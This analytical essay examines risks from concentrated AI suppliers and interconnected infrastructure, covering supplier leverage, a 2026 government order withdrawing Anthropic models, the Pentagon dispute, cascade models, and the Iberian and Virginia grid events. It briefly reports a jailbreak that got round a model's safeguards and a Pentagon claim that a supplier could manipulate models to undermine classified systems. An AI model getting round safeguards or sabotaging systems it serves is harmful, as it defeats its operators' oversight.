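Schneier and Sanders call the concentration of wealth and power in AI companies the greatest existential risk facing society today. Their evidence is mainly about money and politics. US companies are spending about three quarters of a trillion dollars on data centres in 2026, and political groups linked to Anthropic and OpenAI spent millions on opposing sides of a New York congressional primary. This evidence shows that the companies can influence politicians, but not how one of them might put pressure on a utility,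 which a supplier could do through price, terms, access or knowledge.

The simplest form of this control is over price. Suppose a utility has let its planning team go, and replacing its AI supplier would cost £2 million in recruitment, training and new software. The supplier could then raise its charges by almost £2 million over the life of the contract before the utility would save money by leaving. The longer the utility goes without its own planners, the more leaving is likely to cost.

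A supplier can also change the terms of use. When Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model, it began keeping customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get round the model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), this carried "real costs" in its relations with customers. Even if the reason was good, a utility that did not want details of its network on someone else's servers would have had to accept the change or use another model.

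AI suppliers control access because they decide who gets a model and when. Anthropic, for example, left makers of industrial control equipment out of its first release of Mythos. Suppliers also have a less visible advantage in knowledge. They can learn from customers' requests what equipment the customers have and what goes wrong with it, while customers and regulators learn about the model mostly from the supplier. PYMNTS, a payments news site, reports that Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US telecoms regulator, similarly identifies data, computing power and closed models as the chokepoints where a few companies could gain control.

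AI companies have less of this leverage if customers can easily switch suppliers. A month after their essay on data centres, Schneier and Sanders (2026) wrote in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that AI models are "basically commodities" and that free competitors are only a few months behind. If so, no supplier can charge much more than the others. The two essays are compatible only if the companies have more power over politics than over individual customers. Even if similar models are available, a utility may still find it hard to switch because it has lost staff and built software around the model it uses.

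### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, days after launching its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received an order to stop all foreign nationals from using them. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. The ban covered citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). Anthropic could not easily separate users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

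According to the risk analysis company RANE (2026), the order followed a report from Amazon about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, which worried the White House because China might gain access to Mythos 5. Anthropic disputed the danger, saying that the technique it had seen found only a few minor, already known flaws and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. The letter gave no details of the government's concern, so outsiders had mainly Anthropic's account.

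Every customer lost the two new models but kept the older ones. Anthropic spoke of "hundreds of millions of people", but none of these reports names a utility that lost a service. The models had been available so briefly that few operators can have come to depend on them. The power and water organisations joining Project Glasswing were due to use the older Mythos Preview, which the order did not mention, so they could probably continue their search for flaws. According to the legal publication Lawfare, the two new models returned on 1 July.

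The withdrawal therefore did little visible harm to infrastructure, but it showed that a government can use its power over one supplier to cut off customers around the world on the same day. A water company in Canada or Japan would have had no say in the decision and no warning. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent and fair legal process. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's advice to clients, suggests that AI developers and their customers may now need to check users' nationality. A utility with engineers from several countries could then have to bar some of them from using the tools in its control room because of their nationality.

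### The Pentagon and its supplier

The other dispute began with Anthropic's contracts, which prohibited using its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes its timeline from a court opinion. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, ordered the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree, and it refused.

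*Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”* (Mortlock, Mosman and Levine, 2026) reports that President Trump told every federal agency on 27 February to stop using Anthropic's technology. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the Pentagon's systems was a supply-chain risk. Three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

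The Pentagon's users had up to six months to replace Claude, compared with a few hours for customers in June. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that contractors could no longer use Claude on defence contracts. A court in California temporarily blocked Trump's wider ban, but the government appealed. Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance* reported that some companies said they would stop using Claude in government work anyway, to avoid trouble. Their caution meant that the ban could still affect people the court had protected.

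The Pentagon's case against Anthropic was an argument about dependence. The Pentagon claimed that Anthropic might "pull the plug" because of its views on AI safety, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Hegseth also argued that the company could manipulate its models to undermine classified systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Anthropic replied that it could not control the models once the military was using them. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defended the Pentagon, arguing that a supplier of critical AI creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses.

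Two courts reached opposite conclusions about two parallel designations. On 27 August a judge in California set one aside as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The judge noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating with Anthropic and that the government was discussing uses for its Mythos model, neither of which suggested a real fear of sabotage. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two to one. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably agree to rehear it.

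The Pentagon was right that a customer should worry about a supplier who can change or withdraw an essential service. But the Pentagon could turn to other AI companies that accepted its terms and punish the one that did not, while a town's water company can do neither. The dispute also makes it harder to say what public control means. Unlike the government, Anthropic is not elected, yet one of its two limits was meant to protect voters from surveillance by their government. And customers suddenly lost Anthropic's models in June because of a government order.

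### The case for a few large suppliers

Concentration has advantages, and probably the most important is that it spreads the cost of security across more customers. A security team that costs £10 million a year adds £10 to each customer's annual bill if the supplier has a million customers, but £10,000 if it has a thousand. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic worked with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations, which together spent thousands of hours trying to break its safeguards. A small developer could not easily arrange such testing, and a small utility certainly could not.

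A regulator can also supervise five companies more thoroughly than five hundred. The June order took effect within hours because the government had to contact only one company. If Fable 5 had been as dangerous as the government apparently feared, that speed would have been valuable.

Supervision gets harder, though, when the government needs the companies it supervises. In May the administration was defending its designation of Anthropic in court while looking for ways to use Mythos against cyberattacks. A regulator in that position cannot convincingly threaten to shut the supplier down. Large companies can also spend money to help choose the politicians who oversee them, and a fault at one company may affect many customers at once. Concentration may therefore suit a country with strong, independent regulators better than one where officials and suppliers depend on each other.

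### What it would cost to depend less

Schneier and Sanders propose that if OpenAI and Anthropic fail in the financial markets, the US government should take them over and turn their research arms into national laboratories that answer to Congress. Local or regional utilities would run the data centres. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already have public AI laboratories. Public ownership would give voters some influence over prices and terms, but not necessarily over access, because owning the supplier would make it even easier for the government to switch a model off, as it did in June. Several readers of Schneier's blog objected, either because they did not trust the current administration with such control or because they thought a government with a $1.9 trillion deficit should not pay for it.

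The proposal also depends on the companies losing their value. Noahpinion's *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money* argues that an AI bubble now looks less likely, because AI agents that write software earn so much. If that is right, the government would have to buy companies that investors have talked of valuing at a trillion dollars.

Open weights would give a utility more independence than public ownership. When a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, anyone can download a copy and run it. The developer cannot later withdraw that copy, raise its price or read what its users type. The June order would not have affected a utility with its own copy. But the utility's model would be some months behind the best, and the utility would have to provide the computers, security and updates. No one could recall the model if it turned out to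 be dangerous. Small utilities would probably pay another company to run it for them, so they would depend on a supplier again, though one they could replace more easily.

Portability, the ability to move work to another supplier without starting again, lets customers keep using the best models. If Anthropic was right that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, a customer with an OpenAI account and suitable software could have continued that sort of work the same evening. Keeping a second model ready to draft reports takes little effort, but if a model adjusts pumps, engineers would have to repeat the safety tests for the second model and for every new version of either. Portability would not help if the government sent the same order to every American supplier.

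Domestic supply protects a country from foreign orders of that kind, but not from its own government. It would not have helped American utilities in June, since their supplier was already domestic. It is also the most expensive remedy if it means building models to rival the best, because few governments could match even a fraction of what US companies are spending on data centres. Running open-weight models in domestic data centres would be cheaper, and those models would be good enough for many uses, such as forecasting demand.

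Most utilities would probably do best with portability for tools that only advise, and a model they can run themselves for any AI that controls equipment. Neither would have helped the town in the dry summer, whose supplier did nothing wrong. The town needed operators who could still run the network another way, and a council that had decided before the drought who should get the water.

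## Does connecting systems make large failures more likely?

Engineers connect power grids so that one region can help another when a power station fails, but the same lines can carry a fault from one region to the next. Perrow advised cutting any connection that a system does not need. Using AI to manage infrastructure would add connections, because the AI would have to read sensors and control equipment. Physicists and engineers have built mathematical models to find out whether connections do more to prevent large failures or to spread them. Their results conflict, and two recent failures, one in Spain and Portugal and one in Virginia, help explain why.

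### Two networks that need each other

The best-known model appears in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2009), by Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues. The version *Nature* published in 2010 gives Italy's blackout of September 2003 as a real example. Power stations shut down, disabling parts of a communications network, which in turn shut down more power stations.

Suppose a power network and a communications network have the same number of nodes. Within each network, links join nodes at random, with an average of k links per node. Each power station is paired with one computer, which controls the station and runs on its electricity, so if either fails, the other does too. A node also fails if it is cut off from the largest connected cluster in its own network.

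When some power stations fail at random, the computers that depend on them fail too, which splits the communications network into clusters. Computers outside the largest cluster stop working, and so do the power stations that depend on them. This leaves new gaps in the power network, and the failures pass back and forth until no more stations or computers fail.

Let p be the fraction of nodes that survive the initial failure, and P the fraction still working at the end. The chance that none of a node's links leads to the working cluster is exp(−kP), so the chance that at least one does is 1 − exp(−kP). For a single network, this gives:

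P = p(1 − exp(−kP))

In the coupled pair, a node and its partner must each have such a link, so the bracket appears twice:

P = p(1 − exp(−kP))²

The square changes how the system fails. When P is very small, 1 − exp(−kP) is close to kP. In a single network, the right-hand side is then about pkP, so even a tiny cluster can sustain itself if p is above 1/k. As more nodes fail, the cluster shrinks smoothly to nothing. In the pair, the right-hand side is about pk²P², which is always smaller than P when P is small enough. A tiny cluster therefore cannot survive, and the system has either a fairly large working cluster or none. The large cluster disappears when p falls below 2.4554/k, just before which it still contains a fraction 1.2564/k of the nodes.

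With four links per node, a single network fragments after losing 75 per cent of its nodes. The coupled pair collapses after losing about 39 per cent, at a point where 31 per cent of its nodes were still working. Solving the two equations for k = 4 gives these results:

| Nodes knocked out at the start | Still working in a single network | Still working in each coupled network |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
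| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 40% | 53% | 0% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% |

After a loss of 30 per cent, the connected pair looks only a little worse than the single network. An operator whose system had survived several shocks of that size might reasonably think it robust, but a slightly larger shock could make the whole system fail.

Buldyrev and colleagues also found that highly connected hubs become a weakness when two networks are coupled. A single network with a few such hubs usually survives random failures, because most failures miss the hubs. In a coupled pair, a hub may depend on a partner node with only one or two links of its own, and it fails when that partner does.

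### Results that point the other way

Few real systems depend on each other so completely. Some power stations, for example, can run on local controls. *Interdependent networks* (Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin, 2010), by three of the same physicists, models a case in which every communications node needs the power network but only some power nodes need communications. If fewer than about 21 per cent of power nodes need communications, the networks no longer collapse suddenly. Failures still pass between them, but the working cluster shrinks gradually as the initial damage increases.

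This suggests a target for designers, but the 21 per cent figure applies to networks whose links join nodes at random, regardless of distance. *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks* (2012) reports that two coupled lattices, in which each node links only to its nearest neighbours, collapse abruptly at any level of coupling above zero. Power lines mostly join nearby places, so a grid company should not treat 21 per cent as safe.

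Other connections let systems share load. Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011) studied these with a "sandpile" model in *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*. Grains of sand, which stand for load, fall on random nodes. When a node holds more than it can carry, it topples and passes one grain to each neighbour, which may then topple too.

The study began with two almost separate networks and added links between them. As the share of nodes with a link to the other network rose from 0.05 to 7.5 per cent, the chance of a cascade covering more than half of one network fell by 70 per cent, because the other network absorbed some of the load. With many more links, the chance rose again. More cascades spread from each network to the other, and the extra links let the whole system hold more load, which led to larger cascades.

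The number of links that is best for one network is not the best for both together. Two grid companies could each build links to reduce their own large blackouts and unintentionally make a very large joint blackout possible. If their grids differ in size or condition, the companies will also disagree about how many links to build. Brummitt and colleagues tested their method on the real layouts of two neighbouring grids in the south-eastern United States, which had only eight connections between them. However, their model represents electricity as sand moving between neighbouring points in the network, which is a crude substitute.

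Korkali, Veneman and colleagues used more realistic physics in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (2014; final version 2017). When a power line fails, its load shifts to parallel routes, so the next line to overload may be hundreds of miles away. The researchers calculated these flows on a model of the Polish grid with 2,383 nodes, and added a communications network and a control centre. Every simulated minute, the centre collected readings from the nodes it could reach and ordered cuts in demand and generation to relieve overloaded lines.

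They then knocked out 5 per cent of the nodes at random, repeated this a thousand times for each estimate, and counted how often the grid could still serve at least half its demand. They tried three versions of the link between power and communications:

- Communications had reliable batteries and kept working when the power failed. More coupling made the grid more robust.
- Communications could fail along with the local power supply, and the grid then lost sight of that area. More coupling still made the grid more robust.
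- In addition, any node that lost its communications immediately lost all its generation and demand. More coupling made the grid less robust.

Under Buldyrev's rules, the same Polish network did best with no coupling. Korkali and colleagues considered the most pessimistic version of their model unrealistic, because engineers design power and communications equipment to prevent that kind of failure.

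### Why the models disagree

Connections serve different functions in each model. In Buldyrev's, they only create dependence. A node gains nothing from having a partner and fails if it loses one, so adding connections can only do harm. In Brummitt's, a connection can carry excess load away, and in Korkali's it carries the measurements and commands that stop a cascade. *Percolation in Interdependent and Interconnected Networks* (2011) likewise distinguishes links that make one node depend on another from links that simply join two networks, and notes that real systems often contain both.

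The result also depends on how long a node can keep working without its partner. Buldyrev's nodes fail at once, whereas a telephone exchange with charged batteries may last for hours. At Transelec's control building in Chile, engineers had planned for the most favourable of Korkali's versions, in which communications have backup power. When the batteries failed, the outcome matched the middle version, in which the grid company could no longer monitor its substations but crews could still operate them.

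The control centre in Korkali's model acts once a minute, which is fast enough when lines take time to overheat, but most of Chile's grid collapsed too quickly for such a centre to help. Korkali and colleagues also assumed normal voltages throughout the grid, a common simplification that makes the calculation manageable. Their model therefore cannot represent a blackout caused by high voltage, such as the one in Spain and Portugal.

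### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025 the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal failed together, cutting power to more than 50 million people. ENTSO-E's expert panel investigated the causes for most of a year, and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* describes the panel's 472-page final report in detail.

Voltage on an alternating-current grid depends on reactive power, which moves back and forth between equipment without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage. Long high-voltage lines produce it when they carry little current, which raises the voltage. Operators have to balance the production and absorption of reactive power in every region.

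Shortly after noon, power began to swing back and forth across the grid. One oscillation, from 12:03 to 12:08, came from power electronics in southern Spain. In another, from 12:19 to 12:22, distant parts of the European grid swung against each other. Spanish and French operators reduced exports from Spain and reconnected some lines. These steps stopped the oscillations but also left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage, although it was still within limits at 12:32.

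Then several large wind and solar plants cut their output by about 500 megawatts. Spanish rules had them absorb reactive power in proportion to their output, regardless of voltage, so the cut reduced their absorption just when the grid needed more of it. Rooftop solar panels also began to switch themselves off.

ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a set of slides for the press, gives the sequence that followed. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected because of high voltage, taking 355 megawatts of generation with it. Another 727 megawatts disconnected near Badajoz at 12:33:16, and 928 megawatts more across five provinces a second later. Each loss removed equipment that had been absorbing reactive power, which pushed the voltage higher and disconnected more plants. At 12:33:19 the Iberian generators began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe. Two seconds later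 all the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected.

Spain's grid operators had shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, which could have helped hold the voltage down. When the voltage began to climb, about 58 per cent of the reactor capacity was connected. Staff had to switch in the rest by hand and ran out of time. They had disconnected some reactors only minutes before, when the oscillations made the voltage dip. Spain's rules also left no margin between the highest voltage allowed on the main grid, 435 kilovolts, and the voltage up to which some power stations had to stay connected. Some stations disconnected below that voltage because their owners had set the protection too low.

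The automatic load-shedding worked as intended, but engineers had designed it to respond to falling frequency. Cutting off customers does not lower high voltage, and can raise it further by reducing the load on the lines.

The failures in this cascade spread within one power network, through a voltage that all the plants shared, rather than back and forth between power and communications as in Buldyrev's model. Korkali's work fits better in one respect, because the panel recommended automatic control of the shunt reactors, which would add a control link to the grid to make it safer. But that link would have to act within seconds, preferably without waiting for a distant control centre.

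### What the links to neighbours did

Portugal blacked out because its grid was connected to Spain's. According to the panel's slides, no Portuguese generation had disconnected before 12:33:18, by which time the Spanish cascade was almost complete. A separate Portuguese grid would probably have kept its power that day, but it would have had to cover its own breakdowns without help the rest of the time.

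France was also connected to Spain, but it lost power only briefly, in a small area near the border. Protective relays opened the lines between the two countries as Spain's grid fell out of sync, and ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* records no significant disturbance in the rest of Europe. The number of links therefore mattered less than where the grid could split and whether it split before the fault spread.

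The same links then helped with the recovery. Operators can restart a grid after a blackout from black-start plants, which need no outside supply, or with power from a neighbouring grid. Spain used both methods, but attempts to build up the grid from local plants failed in several regions, including Galicia and Andalusia, and operators had to re-energise those regions from neighbouring areas. France and Morocco also supplied power. The eastern part of the connection with France was live again by 13:35, about an hour after the collapse, according to ENTSO-E (2025).

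Portugal had more difficulty restarting, and its two black-start plants succeeded only at 16:11 and 17:26, after earlier attempts had failed. At 18:36 operators re-energised a line from Spain, which sped up the work. Portugal's transmission grid was complete again at 00:22 and Spain's at about 04:00. By 07:00, the Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica, had restored 99.95 per cent of demand (Red Eléctrica, 2025).

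Both governments asked the European Union to support new links. But Damian Cortinas, who chairs ENTSO-E's board, told Reuters that doubling the capacity would neither have prevented the blackout nor sped up the recovery, according to The Sun (Malaysia)'s *Iberian blackout first known caused by excessive voltage, report says*. Both positions can be consistent with the timeline. One live line gives a dead grid a stable voltage and frequency to build on, and after that the pace depends largely on how quickly staff can reconnect power stations and customers without unbalancing supply and demand.

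Voice systems were down at this stage at some local distribution companies and power stations, although those of the national grid operators kept working. Power Magazine lists these failures among the problems that slowed restoration, and the panel recommended at least 24 hours of backup for communications that do not rely on public networks. So Iberia had the mutual dependence in Buldyrev's model, but it delayed the recovery rather than causing the collapse.

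### Data centres that leave the grid together

In Virginia, the danger to the power grid came from its customers. Northern Virginia has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centres, which run AI as well as ordinary internet services. At about 19:00 on 10 July 2024, a device that protects a 230-kilovolt line from lightning failed and caused a short circuit. According to NERC's *Incident Review*, this routine fault led to the sudden loss of about 1,500 megawatts of demand, all from data centres.

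Most faults on overhead lines clear by themselves, for instance when a branch falls away. Relays therefore disconnect a faulty line, wait briefly and try to reconnect it. These relays were set to try three times, mostly alternating between the two ends of the line. The fault was permanent, so each attempt caused another short circuit, and the area had six in 82 seconds. Each lasted less than a tenth of a second, but voltage on the faulty part of the circuit fell to between 25 and 40 per cent of normal.

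Data centres have batteries or flywheels that take over instantly when the voltage dips. With batteries, the computers normally return to the grid within moments. But many sites also had a control that moved them to backup power if it detected three dips within a minute, and kept them there until somebody switched them back by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid at that moment and stayed off for hours.

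The relays and the data centres' controls all worked as intended. Trying a line again makes sense if most faults are brief, and leaving the grid after three dips makes sense if repeated dips mean serious trouble. But nobody had examined the two rules together, and the result was the kind of unexpected interaction that Perrow described.

When demand suddenly disappears, generators briefly produce too much power, so the frequency rises. The lines also carry less power, so the voltage rises, as it had in Iberia. In 2024 neither reached a dangerous level. The frequency peaked at 60.047 hertz, compared with the normal 60, and operators switched off equipment that was supporting the voltage. But they had not expected the loss, because grid companies had traditionally planned for large power stations to fail, not for large customers to disconnect at the same time.

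In Parshani's model, a node that can survive without its partner makes the whole system safer. Virginia's data centres kept working on backup power, but their switch to it disturbed the grid by removing their demand. A model in which nodes either work or fail cannot show this, because the data centres did not fail.

A similar loss of about 1,500 megawatts followed in February 2025. On 22 July 2026, about 3,800 megawatts of load was lost at once. Wharton (2026), in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, called it the largest such event in the history of PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and all or part of 12 other states. Load at Dominion, the local utility, fell by 22 per cent in about a minute.

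This time there was a real cascade. A conductor had pulled loose from its fitting, apparently because somebody had not tightened the bolts properly. According to Dominion's preliminary timeline, about 2,970 megawatts of demand left the grid first. The voltage rose, and 67 seconds later roughly 1,100 more followed. The frequency reached 60.092 hertz, but PJM brought supply and demand back within limits in nine of the 30 minutes its rules allowed. Most of the grid absorbed the shock easily, which is an advantage of a large, connected system. A small isolated grid that lost 3,800 megawatts of demand could have collapsed.

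Larger disconnections are possible. The two main clusters of data centres in northern Virginia have reached separate peaks of about 4,250 and 2,190 megawatts. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, thought that the sites were "disconnecting too early", according to PJM. This is understandable, because a few minutes on diesel cost the owners much less than damaged computers, but most of the risk from disconnecting falls on the grid's other users.

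### What NERC has found and required

NERC's review of the 2024 event, published in January 2025, left open, among other questions, whether large electricity users should have to register with NERC, which would make them subject to its reliability standards. NERC advised grid companies to ask large customers for accurate models of how their equipment responds to faults, and to consider data centres when setting the relays that reconnect lines. It also recommended that operating agreements limit how fast these customers return, because 1,500 megawatts coming back at once could be as disruptive as losing them.

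In September 2025 NERC issued an alert recommending better practices. The replies showed that grid companies generally lacked sufficient processes for these loads, according to NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), a stronger "Level 3" alert issued on 4 May 2026. Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026) notes that this was only the third Level 3 alert in NERC's history. By then NERC had seen large drops in demand and strong oscillations that happened within seconds and left operators "little or no room for real-time responses", according to its *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026).

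The May alert set out seven "essential actions", which include modelling the loads, studying how they respond to faults, testing new sites before they open, installing faster recorders and agreeing how data centres and grid operators will communicate. The law firm Morgan Lewis points out in *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026) that these actions are not mandatory and carry no penalties, although NERC's update said companies "must implement" them. Companies did have to acknowledge the alert and answer 33 questions by 3 August.

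NERC must submit its binding standards to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission by 31 December 2026, and it plans to register the owners and operators of the largest computing sites. Wharton said in August that the drafts would require grid companies to set conditions for connecting these sites and to collect the data needed to model them. This first set of standards will not specify how deep or how long a voltage dip a data centre must tolerate without disconnecting from the grid. Wharton expected that requirement in 2027, so grid companies will have better information about the problem before any national rule requires data centres to stay connected during voltage dips.

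### What data would settle the question

The most useful missing data would show which equipment stops when each important link between power, communications and water fails, how soon it stops, and whether staff can work around the loss. Researchers could then replace Buldyrev's assumption of instant failure, or Parshani's chosen percentage, with measurements. Somebody would have to disconnect the supply and time how long the equipment ran, because a battery's rated life would not be enough, as Transelec discovered.

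Researchers would also need the settings that make equipment disconnect from the grid, and fast recordings of what it did. Investigators had trouble getting these even after a blackout as large as Iberia's. According to Digital Substation, there were too few synchronised measuring devices for investigators to reconstruct the oscillations fully. Evidence about rooftop solar came from just two manufacturers. In Virginia, NERC learned about the counting controls by talking to data-centre owners after the event.

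Blackout records alone would give a biased answer, because they include the times when a connection spread a fault but omit most of the times when it prevented a blackout. A grid operator could correct this by logging every serious fault, including those customers never noticed, and noting whether neighbouring grids helped or made the fault worse. Very large blackouts are so rare that even decades of records would contain only a few. Smaller events are more common, but Brummitt's results are a reason not to simply extrapolate from them, since the amount of connection that reduces large cascades in one network can make small ones more frequent.

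Simulation could fill some of that gap. The Iberian panel recommended saving a common model of the European grid immediately after any major event. Engineers could then replay the event with a link removed, or with automatic reactors, and compare the outcomes. They would first have to check that the model reproduced the actual event, including the voltages. Nothing comparable exists for a society's power, water and communications together. The review *Network resilience* (2020) describes cascades between such systems as hard to evaluate.

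Secrecy will limit any such project. Brummitt and colleagues had to remove sensitive details from their maps of two small American grids, and a complete map of which equipment depends on which would also help an attacker. Regulators could hold the full data and let approved researchers run their models on it and publish only the results. Companies would still have to supply the data. The Iberian panel wanted a permanent framework for sharing it so that legal negotiations would not delay the next investigation.

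## Do shared AI models and cloud providers fail together?

Common-cause failures can affect systems that are not connected to each other. They are a particular problem for backups. Transelec's main and backup control systems, for example, lost power together.

### How a shared cause weakens a backup

Reliability engineers often estimate the effect with the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. As Rausand and Lundteigen explain in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, the model divides each unit's failures into those that strike it alone and those that strike every unit at once. Beta (β) is the fraction that strike every unit. If each of two units fails with probability q when someone needs it, the chance that both fail is roughly:

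((1 − β)q)² + βq

Suppose a pump and its spare each fail one time in a hundred. If their failures were independent, both would fail one time in 10,000. If a tenth of each pump's failures also hit the other, the chance is 0.009² + 0.001, or about 0.0011, which is eleven times as high. A third pump would cut the risk a hundredfold if failures were independent, but here it cuts the risk only from 0.00108 to 0.00100, because nearly all of it comes from shared failures. Halving the fraction of failures that are shared would nearly halve the risk with two pumps.

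Engineers seldom have data on enough breakdowns to measure β, so they often estimate it from checklists. The checklist in IEC 61508, a widely used safety standard, gives values between 1 and 10 per cent for sensors and for devices such as valves. The model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause always disables every unit.

Rausand and Lundteigen distinguish the root cause of a shared failure from the "coupling factor" that exposes several units to it, such as the same software, the same maintenance staff or the same room. A utility cannot repair flaws in its supplier's AI model, but it can choose a backup that does not use that model.

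### Outages at shared suppliers

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a routine update to Falcon, a program that looks for intruders on Windows computers. The update required Falcon to read 21 pieces of data when the software supplied only 20, so Falcon read memory it should not have and Windows crashed. Because Falcon loads as Windows starts, many machines crashed again whenever they restarted, and a spare computer was no help if it also ran Falcon. Microsoft estimated that the update hit 8.5 million machines, fewer than 1 per cent of all Windows computers, but many were at airlines, banks and hospitals.

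A fault at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, began on the night of 19 October 2025 in its Virginia region. Computers there find an AWS database called DynamoDB through an entry in the internet's address system. AWS runs three copies of the program that updates this entry, in separate locations, so that the others can carry on if one crashes. One copy fell behind and wrote an old set of addresses over a newer one just as another copy was deleting old sets, which left the database with no address. Running extra copies had made this fault possible. Engineers restored the entry in under three hours, but other AWS services depended on the database, and full recovery took more than 14 hours. Lloyds Bank and the messaging service Signal were among those disrupted.

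Cloudflare, which filters and speeds up traffic for about a fifth of websites, failed on 18 November 2025. A change to database permissions doubled the size of a file that Cloudflare uses to recognise automated visitors. As the file spread through the network, it exceeded a fixed limit in the software that handles traffic and crashed it. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours. The outage disrupted both ChatGPT and Claude, so a customer who kept accounts with OpenAI and Anthropic in case one failed could have lost access to both.

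None of these faults started in an AI model, but AI services run on the same kind of infrastructure. On 10 June 2025 a routine operating-system update disconnected many of OpenAI's servers from the network, and ChatGPT was unreliable for much of the day. The US government's order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also cut off every customer at once.

Recovery depended on where the damage was. AWS and Cloudflare could repair their own systems, and their customers' services then mostly came back. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the affected computers one at a time, and Delta Air Lines was still cancelling flights days later. An AI model that a utility reaches over the internet would probably come back once its provider fixed the fault, but after a faulty update to AI software on pump controllers, engineers might have to visit every pump.

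### How concentrated the suppliers are

The OECD's *Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025) describes the layers of infrastructure beneath AI models, including chips, data centres, cloud computing, power, cooling and broadband. Another OECD paper finds more competition among the models, where prices have fallen and the lead has changed hands repeatedly. It finds that computing power, data and skilled staff are much more concentrated, and that the risks to competition are likely to grow. Synergy Research Group, a market analyst, estimated that Amazon, Microsoft and Google took about 63 per cent of world spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025.

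In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority, UK financial firms named the outside suppliers they use for AI. The top three accounted for 73 per cent of the cloud providers named, 44 per cent of the model providers and 33 per cent of the data providers.

Market share is only a rough guide to common-cause risk, because two suppliers may sell the same product under different names. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) warns that an insurer that switches vendors may keep the same exposure if both vendors build on the same model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that when a model is used across many sectors, even its developers find it hard to track which applications rely on it.

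### Harm without a breakdown

A shared model can also do damage while it works normally. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that when several employers rank applicants with the same algorithm, their decisions can become worse overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than the people it replaces.

Suppose two employers, in random order, each hire one of three applicants, who are worth 10, 1 and 0 to either employer. A human recruiter ranks the applicants correctly 80 per cent of the time and otherwise moves the best one to last place. An algorithm makes the same mistake only 10 per cent of the time. If both employers use the algorithm, both overlook the best applicant whenever it errs, or 10 per cent of the time. If each has its own recruiter, and the recruiters err independently, both overlook that applicant only 4 per cent of the time.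 The two hires together are worth an average of 10 with the algorithm and 10.6 with the recruiters.

Even so, each employer does better with the algorithm, whatever the other does. If the other uses a recruiter, switching to the algorithm raises an employer's average hire from 5.3 to 5.85. If the other uses the algorithm, going back to a recruiter lowers it from 5 to 4.95. So both choose the algorithm, and their hires average 5 instead of 5.3. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that this can happen under common conditions, not that it always does. A regulator who checked a utility's pipes with the utility's own inspection software would similarly lose the benefit of a second opinion.

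Sharing components can also make AI systems' errors fall on the same people more often. Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, compared how often every system fails the same person with how often that would happen by chance. If two employers each wrongly reject a fifth of applicants, 4 per cent would be wrongly rejected by both by chance. If the figure is 12 per cent, the shared failure rate is three times the expected level. In the study, sharing training data reliably made systems fail the same people more often. The effect of sharing a pre-trained model depended on how developers had adapted it.

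### Do models from different suppliers make the same mistakes?

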